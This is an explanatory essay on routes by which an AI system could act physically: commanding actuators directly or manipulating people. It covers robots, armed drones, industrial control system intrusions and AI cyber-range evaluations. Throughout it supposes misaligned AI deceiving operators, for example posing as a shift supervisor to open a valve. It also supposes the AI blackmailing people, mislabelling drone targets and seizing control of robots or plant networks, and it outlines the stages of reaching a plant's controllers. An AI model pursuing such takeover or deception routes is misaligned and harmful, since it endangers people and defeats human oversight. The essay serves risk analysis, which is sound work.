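# How an AI system could affect the physical world: controlling machines or influencing people

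## What does it mean for an AI system to act on the physical world?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that outputs data, such as text, images, program code and commands to other programs. This data changes nothing in the physical world until a machine or a person acts on it. For example, a motor turns when it receives a command, or someone reads a message and follows the instructions in it. People who study AI risk care about both routes mainly because of misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. A misaligned system would not be dangerous if no machine or person ever acted on its output, so how dangerous it could be depends on which machines would carry out its commands and which people would go along with it.

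In *To Interact With the Real World, AI Will Gain Physical Intelligence*, the roboticist Daniela Rus (2025) wrote that AI models had so far stayed largely in the digital world, though she expected that to change. Her observation is fair, but people often go further at first and conclude that software cannot do much harm because it has no body.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would be lethal to humanity. In the book's online supplement, under the heading *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, they write that a system with internet access can do anything a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer. It can also get help by paying people, blackmailing them, tricking them or just asking. They compare it to the crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues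 (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, compare it to the leader of an organisation, who could today do the whole job remotely.

This defeats the objection as people usually put it, but it is still an argument from analogy, and the people in the analogies have more than a communication line. The boss in prison has lieutenants who knew him before and a reputation for having people hurt. The remote executive has a contract, a legal identity and a payroll department. An AI system acting on its own behalf would have to build these things, fake them or do without. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention a language model that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist, though by their account the model was not trying to. The episode is evidence that false text can move a crowd. We can infer little from it about the harder question of whether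 a system could deliberately move a particular crowd to a particular place for a purpose.

### One valve, two ways to open it

An AI system uses the direct channel when it commands actuators itself and no person carries out the act. An actuator is a device, such as a motor, a relay or a robot arm, that turns a signal into a physical change. The system uses the human channel when people it has persuaded, paid, deceived or threatened cause the physical effect.

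Suppose a water works has a motor-driven valve on the pipe to a storage tank. A small industrial computer, called a controller, switches the motor on and off. The controller, sensors, network and operator's screen make up an industrial control system, the kind that also runs power grids and factories. An AI system that has gained access to the network sends the controller the command that normally comes from the operator's screen, and the motor opens the valve.

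Now suppose the AI system has no connection to the water works. It poses as the shift supervisor and writes to the operator on duty that the tank is running low. The operator believes the message and opens the valve from the screen.

In both cases, the same command goes to the same controller and the same motor turns, but the obstacles differ. An AI system acting directly has to get past a password, a network boundary or an interlock (a safety device that blocks certain commands in certain conditions). One acting through a person has to get past that person's judgement and any habit the works has of checking such messages by telephone. If the valve had only a handwheel, the system would have to act through a person, while at an unstaffed pumping station direct control could be the only option.

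The false message is manipulation, which is influence that works by deception or by exploiting a weakness. If the tank had really been low and the system had given that as its reason, the message would have been persuasion. Both belong to the human channel, and both would have the same effect on the water.

### Affordances

What a system can do through either channel depends on its affordances, the actions available to it given its tools, permissions and connections. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) traces the term from ecological psychology, where James Gibson introduced it in the 1970s, to design theory. In those fields, an affordance is a relation between an object and its user. For example, a chair lets a creature with human legs and customs sit. The AI literature keeps this relational sense, since a stolen password makes new actions available only to a system that can reach the login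 page.

Bengio and colleagues use the term "affordances" for the extent of an AI's possible actions. Their example of zero affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, a near-total paralysis that leaves the mind intact. They write that such a person cannot act on the world, however intelligent they are. This is slightly overstated, because many people with the condition can still move their eyes, and some spell out sentences that way. Someone who can spell out a sentence can ask a nurse to open the window, which is the most limited form of acting through other people. Bengio and colleagues do recognize this kind of influence in software, since they count an AI system in an isolated test environment as having some affordances because its operators interact with it. An internet connection greatly widens the range of possible actions.

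Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish a system's affordances, which are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, from its permissions, which are its authorisations to use them. A monitoring system at the water works might have a live connection to the valve controller but be forbidden to use it. How well that ban works depends on how it is enforced. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual preprint with no experiments, point out that a system's technical access can exceed its authority, and that a system with no authority may still influence the person who has it.

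### The five links

For either channel to work, five things have to hold: access, competence, compliance, a physical effect, and persistence once others notice.

Access means some connection to the machine or the person. Access to people is usually much easier to get. A machine's operator has an email address and a telephone, whereas its controller may be on a network that can't be reached from the public internet.

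To use a plant's controller, an AI system has to know what each command does in that particular plant. To act through the operator instead, it has to know whom to write to, in whose name, and what that person would find plausible, but it can rely on the operator's knowledge of the plant. Sienicki and Sienicki cite two well-known projects from 2023, ReAct and Toolformer, in which language models learned to call software tools, and they caution that neither shows reliable operation of critical infrastructure. Models have improved a lot since then, but the caution applies just as much to a newer model with a higher score, because doing well on a test of software tools doesn't show that a model can operate a particular plant.

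The machine or the person then has to comply. A controller carries out a valid command unless an interlock stops it. A person may refuse the AI system's request, and can then tell others what it asked. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a real drawback for a scheming system, since some people are harder to persuade than others and every failed attempt risks revealing part of the plan. They suggest that a system might reduce the risk by building trust first, or by nudging someone who is already undecided between two actions.

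Compliance with an instruction does not always produce a physical effect. A valve may open as instructed but cause no harm because the tank has an overflow pipe or another valve upstream is shut. This step is easy to forget because stories about hacking tend to end when the hacker gets in.

The remaining factor is persistence, which Stix and colleagues define as how difficult it is to interrupt the course of the harm. They use it together with severity to grade losses of control, from deviations that people can easily contain up to human extinction. Sooner or later someone notices the water and closes the valve, but the effect can persist if the system keeps acting, for example by opening the valve again or locking the operators out. It can also persist after the system stops, because the damage is already done. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, a single brief action may have lasting consequences,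 so a system can do serious harm even if people shut it down as soon as they discover what it is doing.

An attempt succeeds only if all five links hold, so its chance of success is the product of five conditional probabilities, each assuming that the earlier links held. With an invented figure of 80% for each, the whole chain succeeds about 33% of the time (0.8 to the fifth power). Someone with strong evidence for one link can easily mistake it for evidence for the chain. Repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success, and software can run in many copies. Five independent attempts at 33% would give about an 86% chance that at least one succeeds. But the attempts may not be independent, since the first failure may put every other operator on guard. How much it does so probably matters more than the exact figure for any single link.

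Real cases will often mix the channels. An AI system might trick an employee into handing over a password and then open the valve itself. The order can also be reversed. Bengio and colleagues describe a system that uses hacking to obtain blackmail material or money, then uses those to influence people. Stix and colleagues worry that a future system could manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more affordances and permissions, which would require no break-in. It makes sense to classify a mixed case by whoever or whatever carries out the final act, but the weakest safeguard may be several steps earlier and on the other channel.

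### Could it, would it, and who wanted it?

An AI system's ability to open the valve is a capability, and a tendency to do so unprompted is a propensity. Stix and colleagues define capabilities as the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions, with the best prompting and sufficient resources, and propensities as the behaviours it tends to display in real deployment.

Capability and propensity call for different measurements. In standard test theory, the chance of success on a task rises with ability, by the formula P = σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the chance rises, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that this shape is wrong for propensities, because a system can have too much of a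 tendency as well as too little. They multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which gives a hill-shaped curve with an ideal band in the middle. In one of their examples, a system chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value ($15, against $10 and $5), but a system that is too timid or too reckless will choose wrongly even if its arithmetic is correct.

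They then pushed models from six families towards or away from traits such as risk aversion. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted it better than either alone. This is a useful result about method, but its reach is limited because the questions were easy multiple-choice items and the researchers had induced the traits themselves. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues acknowledge that many propensity tests rely on what a model says it would do, outside any situation with real consequences, and that many confuse unwillingness with inability. A model that leaves the valve alone in a test may have no tendency to open it, but it may also have failed to work out how, or a safety filter may have stopped it.

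Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system as a tool. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that it can begin with a system working exactly as its makers intended. If a criminal has a language model write the supervisor's message and the operator falls for it, that is good evidence about competence and compliance. It is not evidence about whether any model would send such a message on its own, and the criminal may have supplied the access, the money and the choice of target. An experiment in which a model deceives someone without instructions is evidence about propensity, at least in that set-up, even if the deception could not have had any physical effect.

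Some harm fits neither description. Stix and colleagues have a category for pure malfunctions, in which a system fails without an unintended goal behind the failure. A faulty program that opens the valve at midnight would flood the same basement, and an investigator could not tell from the flood alone whether a malfunction caused it.

### From the text channel to the 2014 request

Early discussion considered the most confined case, an AI that could only exchange text. In Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment of 2002, one person played the AI and tried to persuade another, who played its gatekeeper, to release it. Bengio and colleagues still cite Yudkowsky for the point that an AI could get out of a closed computer through its operators. How a released system would then act on the physical world was a separate problem.

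On 28 April 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, put that problem to the public in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* (Grace, 2014). Katja Grace wrote that any scenario of AI takeover (AI systems gaining lasting power over humanity against its will) needs some mechanism by which an AI on a computer gains command of a lot of physical resources. She quoted one existing story, which involves a mail-order laboratory, and asked for others. Suggestions should start from an internet-connected computer and end in "controlling substantial physical resources, or having substantial manufacturing ability". They should preferably use technology that normal scientists would expect within 15 years. Partial ideas, such as taking over a self-driving car, were also welcome. She wanted concrete scenarios to help with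 preparation and because she thought they would probably motivate people more than abstract arguments.

Many of the thread's 123 comments cover one step well and the others only thinly. A commenter called jimrandomh described in some detail how a system could spread between hacked computers using stolen passwords and software updates, but mentioned physical action only at the very end, where the system uses its computers to "operate factory robots". Another, dougclow, thought a system might acquire resources legally by running a very successful business. In reply, leplen questioned whether people would comply, asking if an AI chief executive would control the company or only have the freedom that chief executives normally have. It could negotiate a merger, but it could not tell newly hired scientists to mass-produce nerve gas.

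XiXiDu, a persistent critic, brought up Stuxnet, the computer worm that had allegedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. He wrote that such damage is far from useful control, since nobody could have used the worm to run Iran's nuclear programme for their own ends. This is probably the best point in the thread, because Grace had asked about control of resources, and breaking a machine is much easier than making it work for you. Breaking things can still do harm, but a system that depends on factories and power stations gains little by wrecking them.

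Others disliked the exercise. Lumifer called it a request for scary stories, because it didn't specify the level of technology or the AI's energy needs and motives. MIRI's staff disagreed about it. Louie wrote that this kind of storytelling gives people a false sense of understanding and draws attention to vivid but unlikely scenarios. His colleague lukeprog replied that he had asked for the post himself. Grace allowed 15 years for the technology, a period that ends in 2029.

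## What can AI systems do with robots?

Getting useful work out of a robot takes several layers of software, and general-purpose AI models are much better at some of these layers than at others. The factory robots in jimrandomh's 2014 scenario get only a few words at the end, as if operating them were the easy part.

### From camera image to motor

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, in a post announcing the robot safety lab Convergent Robotics, write that nearly all intelligent robots have to perceive their surroundings, understand their situation and task, make a plan, and turn the plan into movement. An error in any of these steps carries over into whatever comes after it.

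Suppose someone asks a household robot to put a mug in the sink. Its cameras take pictures, sensors in its joints measure how the arm is bent, and it may also have a lidar, which measures distances with a laser. A model that accepts both images and text uses the pictures and the request to write a plan. The plan can be a list of steps in plain English or a short program that calls functions in the robot maker's software, such as a function that drives the robot to a given position.

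A plan like that doesn't contain the path of each finger. In many recent robots, a vision-language-action model takes a picture and an instruction ("grasp the mug") and outputs the movements. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe these models as treating control as next-token prediction, which means they predict the next fragment of movement much as a language model predicts the next fragment of text. The simplest way to do this is to divide each movement into numbered steps. If a joint turns through 180 degrees and has 256 steps, one step is about 0.7 degrees. That moves the tip of a 70-centimetre arm by almost 9 millimetres, which would be precise enough to grasp a mug but not to thread a needle.

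Some newer models avoid the rounding. Alt and colleagues explain that π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, has a separate component that generates a short burst of movement by a method called flow matching. It starts with random numbers x and repeatedly replaces x with x + δ·v(x, t, o). Here o is the current pictures and instruction, t tracks how far the process has got, δ is a small step size, and v is a trained network that gives the direction of the correction. These steps turn the random numbers into a smooth path for the arm.

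The last layer is a low-level controller, which compares each joint's position with its target, often hundreds of times a second, and adjusts the motor. In a simple version, the turning force is k(target − position) − d × speed, where k and d are constants. The joint then behaves as if a spring were pulling it towards the target and a brake were slowing it. This layer has to be separate because a large model can take a second or more to produce an answer, and a walking robot can fall over in less time.

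Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models divide the work similarly. Gemini Robotics-ER (for "embodied reasoning") interprets scenes and plans actions, and a vision-language-action model outputs the movements. Perlo and colleagues consider Gemini Robotics-ER and NVIDIA's Isaac GR00T N1 significant progress in software, but they add that developers were only slowly pairing such models with hardware advanced enough to use them.

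### A language model and a robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much the company's language model, Claude, could help people with the upper layers. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly split eight employees with little robotics experience into two teams and gave each team a four-legged robot to program. Only one team could use Claude. The teams first drove the robot with the manufacturer's handheld controller. Then they had to connect their own computers to it, read its camera and lidar, and write a program to steer it. Finally, the robot had to find a beach ball and bring it back by itself.

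The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half the time. Most of its advantage came from connecting to the robot and its sensors. There are several ways to connect to this model of robot dog, and some of the online information about them is wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim and gave up on the easiest method, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. Once connected to the camera, the team without Claude wrote its steering program faster than the team with Claude, but the program was harder to use. Neither team got its dog to retrieve the ball on its own.

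The team with Claude also made mistakes. It had trained its detector on green balls, and the robot dog at first couldn't find a green ball on green artificial grass. The team also told the dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away. The dog walked towards the people sitting there until an organiser grabbed it and switched it off. A human made this arithmetic error, but the same command from an AI system would have had the same result.

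Claude Opus 4.1, the model in that experiment, could not do the tasks alone because it got stuck on connecting to the robot. In June 2026, a second *Project Fetch* report (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) described a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, attempting most of the same tasks. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot dog, entered the first prompt, approved the model's commands and told it when to go on to the next task. Over three trials, Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to complete the four tasks that both human teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. Opus 4.7 also wrote 1,045 lines of code, about a tenth of what the team with Claude had produced.

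The AI system still could not fetch the ball. Its program got the robot dog into position behind the ball to knock it home, but controlled the pushes poorly. People using the manufacturer's controller had managed to knock the ball home with some practice, because they could see where the last push had sent it and correct the next one. Ilie and colleagues also point out that none of the tasks involved low-level control, such as working out how to move the legs.

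This is good evidence that a language model can get an unfamiliar off-the-shelf robot working from a laptop. The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks, because the people were beginners at robotics and the tasks the model finished were mostly programming. Anthropic was also testing its own product, on only one type of robot. More importantly, its models went from failing to connect at all to finishing in minutes within a year. Ilie and colleagues attribute this to general improvement in the models and say that nobody at Anthropic had made a concerted effort on robotics. If so, later models will probably get better at operating robots even if their developers aren't interested in robots.

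### Handling things

AI systems do less well in tests of handling objects. Alt and colleagues report that models trained on large and varied collections of robot data fail at handling tasks they have not seen before, and do worse with new objects, instructions and surroundings. The model π0.5 has done better, working in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. This ability came from more than general web training, since 97.6% of the examples in the training mixture were a combination of data from various robots, web images, questions about pictures, and subtasks that people had labelled by hand. Alt and colleagues add that vision-language-action models still need to be adapted to the particular task and robot body.

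Developers can have a robot do some of its practice in simulation, where it can drop a thousand mugs without breaking anything. But a model that succeeds in simulation often fails on a real robot, and Perlo and colleagues call this "reality gap" a persistent difficulty. They also worry that robots lack common sense, and give the example of a humanoid that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table. Better general reasoning may not fix this. According to Alt and colleagues, models that can identify a danger in the abstract have failed to act safely when they met it in a concrete situation.

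A robot's hardware also limits what an AI system can do with it. A robot without a sense of touch can't detect that a wet mug is slipping until its camera shows it. When its battery runs down, it needs a charger within reach, and when a gear breaks, it needs a person or another robot with better hands than most robots now have. A video of a robot folding one shirt is not evidence that humanoids can compete with conventional automation. *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*, from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, notes that to compete they have to match it on cycle time (how long each piece of work takes), energy use and maintenance costs.

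### Five million arms, far fewer hands that can move about

By far the largest group of capable robots is in factories. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. Chinese factories already had about 2 million in operation, according to the federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

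The International Federation of Robotics (2026) defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable manipulator with three or more axes of movement. In practice, this is usually an arm on a fixed base that repeats a programmed motion. Alt and colleagues note that under current safety rules, most jobs in which a robot has to touch things require a fence or similar equipment to keep people away. An AI system controlling a welding arm could ruin car bodies or injure someone inside the fence. It could not use the arm to do anything in the next room, and inside the fence it could use only the tool on the end of the arm and whatever the conveyor delivers.

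Mobile robots are fewer, and most have no hands. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The largest group, 117,500 machines, was for transport and logistics, such as moving goods around a warehouse. The true totals are probably higher, because the federation does not scale up its sample of 238 suppliers to the whole industry. Consumers bought another 34.2 million robots, mainly for household chores. A hijacked robot vacuum cleaner could do little with its motor, though it may also have a camera.

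Driverless taxis are stronger and faster. Alt and colleagues describe autonomous vehicles as the branch of robotics with the best-established safety methods, but those methods aim to avoid collisions, whereas a robot that cooks or assembles must constantly touch things. A robotaxi can carry a parcel across a city or hit a pedestrian, but it can't load the parcel.

Humanoids come closest to a general-purpose body, and estimates of how many there are differ widely. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 sales of full-size models, meaning those taller than 140 centimetres, in 2025. *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) cites a figure of roughly 13,000 for the same year from the research firm Omdia. The federation also excluded consumer and military models, according to *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but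 just 7,000 sales worldwide* (Reuters, 2026), and this and the height limit may explain some of the difference. Shipments rose quickly in the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global estimated 19,100, as reported in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (TechRepublic, 2026), while *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (Counterpoint Research, 2026) gave more than 22,000.

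Sources disagree more sharply about what these robots do. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) assigns over 70% of shipments to industrial and commercial uses. Counterpoint Research puts more than 60% in entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data, with 13% in manufacturing and 5% in warehousing and logistics. Both could be right if entertainment, such as dancing in a shopping centre, counts as a commercial use. Counterpoint's categories are more useful here, and they fit the account of Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general. She told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work, and that carmakers were piloting single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants. Most current applications are specialised, and a person often operates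 the robot remotely.

The world has perhaps a few tens of thousands of humanoid robots, many of them in laboratories or stage shows. An AI system that controlled them all would have a workforce the size of a small town's, but the robots would have clumsy hands and constantly need charging and repair.

### Being given a robot, and taking one

An AI system can gain control of a robot because the owner hands it over. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* that AI companies might proudly put their systems in charge of whole fleets of robots. They also think that the longer AI takes to become very capable, the more robots there will be for it to control. Project Fetch is a small example, since a researcher plugged in the laptop. An owner who hands over a fleet also provides the charging stations, spare parts and technicians, and usually has a commercial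 reason to keep the robots running.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a sufficiently smart AI could instead take over other people's robots through hacking or social engineering (tricking people into giving access). Perlo and colleagues report that researchers have published weaknesses in commercial robots and driving assistants that let an outsider bypass their safeguards. An intruder would still lack the technicians who maintain the robots and may lose access once the owner notices, so stolen robots are much better suited to a single act of damage than to weeks of construction.

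It is less clear how long the owner would need to get the robots back. Alt and colleagues point out that shutting down a deployed fleet may require people to go to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection would let the owner stop all the robots at once, but it would also give an intruder a way in. A flaw in one company's software could also affect a large share of all humanoids, because two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, made about three-quarters of those shipped in the first half of 2026, according to figures from Smart Analytics Global. However, an AI system that gained access to different kinds of robots would have to adapt its control software to each kind of body.

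### Armed machines

An armed drone needs almost no dexterity, the skill that other robots lack. It has to fly, recognise a target and hit it, and software can already do much of this. Whether an AI system can act on its own with an armed drone depends mainly on whether someone has given it control of the weapon.

Perlo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI-controlled drones had already been used with lethal intent, but that fully autonomous military robots were not yet widely used in combat. A drone can be called "autonomous" even if its software does not choose whom to attack. It may fly its route without a pilot or, if its radio link fails, keep following a target that a person has already chosen.

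States differ in their rules on who may authorise force. The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is looser than requiring a person to approve every strike. A commander might approve a type of target within a set area and period, and the software would then pick the individual targets.

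If a person has to approve each drone strike, a misaligned system has to deceive that person to attack the wrong target, for example by labelling a bus as a missile launcher. The attack then depends on influencing a person as well as controlling a machine. If people approve strikes in advance, the drone can attack the wrong target without anyone checking the system's choice. Either way, someone will need to rearm and refuel the drone afterwards.

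A coup has so far needed many soldiers willing to take part. Alt and colleagues warn that military automation could reduce the number who have to agree from thousands to a few top-level decision-makers. They are describing human plotters, but the same reduction would help an AI system that had gained control of the command network, because fewer people could refuse its orders. This risk comes from forces that armies might build, since most of today's armed machines still depend on large crews.

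### Is software the bottleneck?

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* that today's robots "seem to be more bottlenecked on their software than on their hardware". They point to the impressive results developers have had from training robot-controlling AIs in fast simulations. If they are right, a much smarter AI could get far more out of existing robots.

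Letting a person control a robot can show whether its body or its software is the limit. If the person can do a job through the robot's body and the robot's own program can't, the body is good enough and the software is at fault. People using a handheld controller got the robot dog to nudge the ball home, and Ilie and colleagues report that a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched it autonomously. Many humanoids also have remote operators, evidently because a person still supplies something that the robots' software lacks.

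Success under remote control shows that a robot's body can do a job, but not that it can do the job thousands of times at factory speed without overheating or wearing out. The International Federation of Robotics lists safety standards, high training and maintenance costs, and a weak business case as the obstacles to wider use of humanoid robots, and says the robots still need more robust manipulation and easier programming. Some of these problems involve software, and others clearly involve hardware.

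Alt and colleagues disagree with a stronger version of the claim, that superintelligent language models would simply "solve" robotics. They reply that acting in the world takes many different physical and mental abilities, so robotics isn't a single problem. They expect AI models to acquire these abilities gradually, through training and use in real settings. They also say that models trained on text and images lack spatial reasoning and intuitive physics, and that advanced robot models will probably need a different architecture from language models.

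The dispute is mostly about where the missing software will come from. Yudkowsky and Soares could be right that software is the bottleneck but wrong about how fast a clever AI could remove it, if the software depends on data that only real robots can collect through contact with real objects. Simulation could supply much of that data, but only if the reality gap closes. Project Fetch gives Yudkowsky and Soares some support, because general training helped with a robot more than one might have expected. But it helped with programming, and neither the team with Claude nor Opus 4.7 alone produced a program that got the robot dog to bring the ball back. Ilie and colleagues think it very likely that current models could program the fetch with more time and supporting software. A more informative test would be whether a model could get an unfamiliar robot to handle soft or slippery parts at the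 speed of a factory line.

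## Could an AI system take over industrial control systems?

Most of the world's actuators are fixed pumps, valves, switches and heaters in power stations, water works and factories, rather than parts of robots. Many of them already take commands from computers. To control this equipment, an AI system would need access to those computers and knowledge of what the equipment does. It would not need robotic hands to turn a valve, because the plant's builders have already fitted motors to the relevant valves.

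### How a plant controls itself

In the water works from the first section, a sensor measures the water level in the storage tank and sends the reading to the controller. This is usually a programmable logic controller. According to AFCEA, an American association for military communications, such controllers also operate equipment such as electrical breakers and gas valves. Many times a second, the controller reads the sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs. The program might open the inlet valve when the water falls below 3 metres and close it when the water rises above 4.

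Operators watch the level on a screen, where they can change those two limits or switch the valve to manual control. In a large plant, the screens are part of a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which collects readings from many controllers and sends commands back to them.

If a mistake could kill people, the plant usually has a separate safety system with its own sensors and controller. Its only job is to bring the process to a safe state, for example by shutting the inlet when the level reaches 4.5 metres, whatever the main controller commands. Suppose the main controls overfill the tank once every ten years, and the safety system fails one time in a hundred. The tank then overflows about once in a thousand years, provided the two failures are independent. That assumption is reasonable for parts that wear out, but not for an intruder, who may be able to disable the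 safety system first and then overfill the tank.

People and simple mechanical parts back up the electronics. The parts include a handwheel on the valve, a switch that disconnects the controller, and a spring-loaded relief valve that uses no software. But an operator will use the handwheel only after noticing that something is wrong. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that a group that US agencies believe is linked to Iran has been attacking controllers in American water, energy and government facilities since at least March 2026. Investigators found that the attackers had altered the data on operators' screens.

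### Getting from the internet to the valve

At a well-run plant, an intruder has to go through several stages. It first has to get from the internet into the office network, where staff read their email. Then it has to find and cross one of the few connections to the control network, often through a server that passes production figures to managers. Once there, it has to pick out the right controller and work out what each output does. The controller's memory may identify a valve only by a number, so the intruder may need an engineer's drawings to learn which pipe the valve is on.

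Many plants are not well run. Hammer recounts in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* how hackers got into a controller at a water pumping station outside Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023. The station's owners had left the controller on the open internet with its original password. US agencies then counted at least 75 compromised controllers of the same make, including at least 34 at water systems. In January 2024, attackers guessed a password in Muleshoe, Texas, and a storage tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes. The Environmental Protection Agency reported in 2024 that over 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic cybersecurity requirements.

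Getting in may therefore be easy, but knowing what to do next usually isn't. Help Net Security describes knowledge of the industrial process as scarce and compares two attacks on Israeli targets. In one, an intruder changed valve settings in a food producer's refrigeration system, and liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. In the other, someone wrote ZionSiphon, malware for water treatment and desalination plants. The code that spreads it through USB sticks was finished, but an error in its target check makes the malware delete itself. Its function for raising chlorine levels would only have added text to a file.

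### What human attackers have managed

The attackers with the most process knowledge have been states, or groups that appear to work for them. The best-known case is the Stuxnet worm, which security researchers discovered in June 2010. It attacked the controllers of the centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium, and changed their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated in 2010 that the worm might have destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. That is about a ninth, less than the fifth XiXiDu mentioned in the 2014 discussion.

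Nobody has published a reliable budget for Stuxnet. The security company Symantec estimated that five to ten core developers might have needed about six months to write it, not counting testers and managers. Ten people working for six months is five person-years, so at $200,000 per person-year the code would have cost about $1 million. The *New York Times* reported that the developers tested their work on real centrifuges. Those centrifuges and the intelligence about the plant probably each cost much more than the code. Journalists have attributed the operation to the United States and Israel, which have not acknowledged it. Iran replaced the broken machines within months, and its enrichment programme continued to grow.

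Two cyberattacks have cut power in Ukraine. On 23 December 2015, intruders disconnected substations belonging to three regional electricity distributors, cutting off about 225,000 customers. They had been in the companies' networks for at least six months. Workers drove to the substations and switched them back on by hand, restoring everyone's power within about six hours. The companies had to work with reduced automation for much longer. On 17 December 2016, malware at a single transmission substation cut about a fifth of Kyiv's power for roughly an hour. Joe Slowik, a security researcher, concluded in 2019 that the attackers had probably also tried to disable protective equipment so that restoring the power would damage the grid. Mistakes in the malware prevented this.

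The 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia was potentially the most dangerous, because the intruders reached the safety system. According to press accounts, they first entered the company's network in 2014. Their code caused a fault that led the safety controllers to shut down the plant, once in June and again in August. The plant reportedly stood idle for about a week after the second shutdown. Nobody was hurt, but better-written code could have left the plant running without its last automatic protection.

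All of these attackers spent months or years preparing. Apart from Stuxnet, their attacks caused hours or days of disruption and little lasting damage. Some attempts achieve nothing. In 2025, pro-Russian hackers tried and failed to disable a thermal power plant in western Sweden, according to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation.

An AI system could plausibly do much of the programming. Replacing the test centrifuges would be harder. A simulation could sometimes take their place, but building an accurate one requires knowing the plant well, and the attackers in Ukraine and Saudi Arabia made mistakes even after months or years of preparation.

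### AI systems on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI systems can carry out cyberattacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. Its range *The Last Ones* imitates a company network with about 20 computers. The AI system has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do the same. In a second range, *Cooling Tower*, the AI system has to complete a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system.

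AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the cyber range *The Last Ones*. The model failed a second range, *Cooling Tower*, but it got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability with industrial equipment. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got stuck in the same part. A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished both ranges, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and CAISI (2026) published the results.

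| Model | Complete runs of *The Last Ones* | Complete runs of *Cooling Tower* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | none |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 | none in the first test |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to show a meaningful difference between GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview. With three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The trend is clearer in the average number of steps completed in *The Last Ones*, which has 32. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and the first Mythos Preview averaged 22. By the summer, the most capable American models averaged 28.5, according to CAISI.

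An attempt is also cheap. A full-length run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost roughly $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. If a better model cost several times as much per run and succeeded 30% of the time, ten independent attempts would cost a few thousand dollars and have a 97% chance of at least one success.

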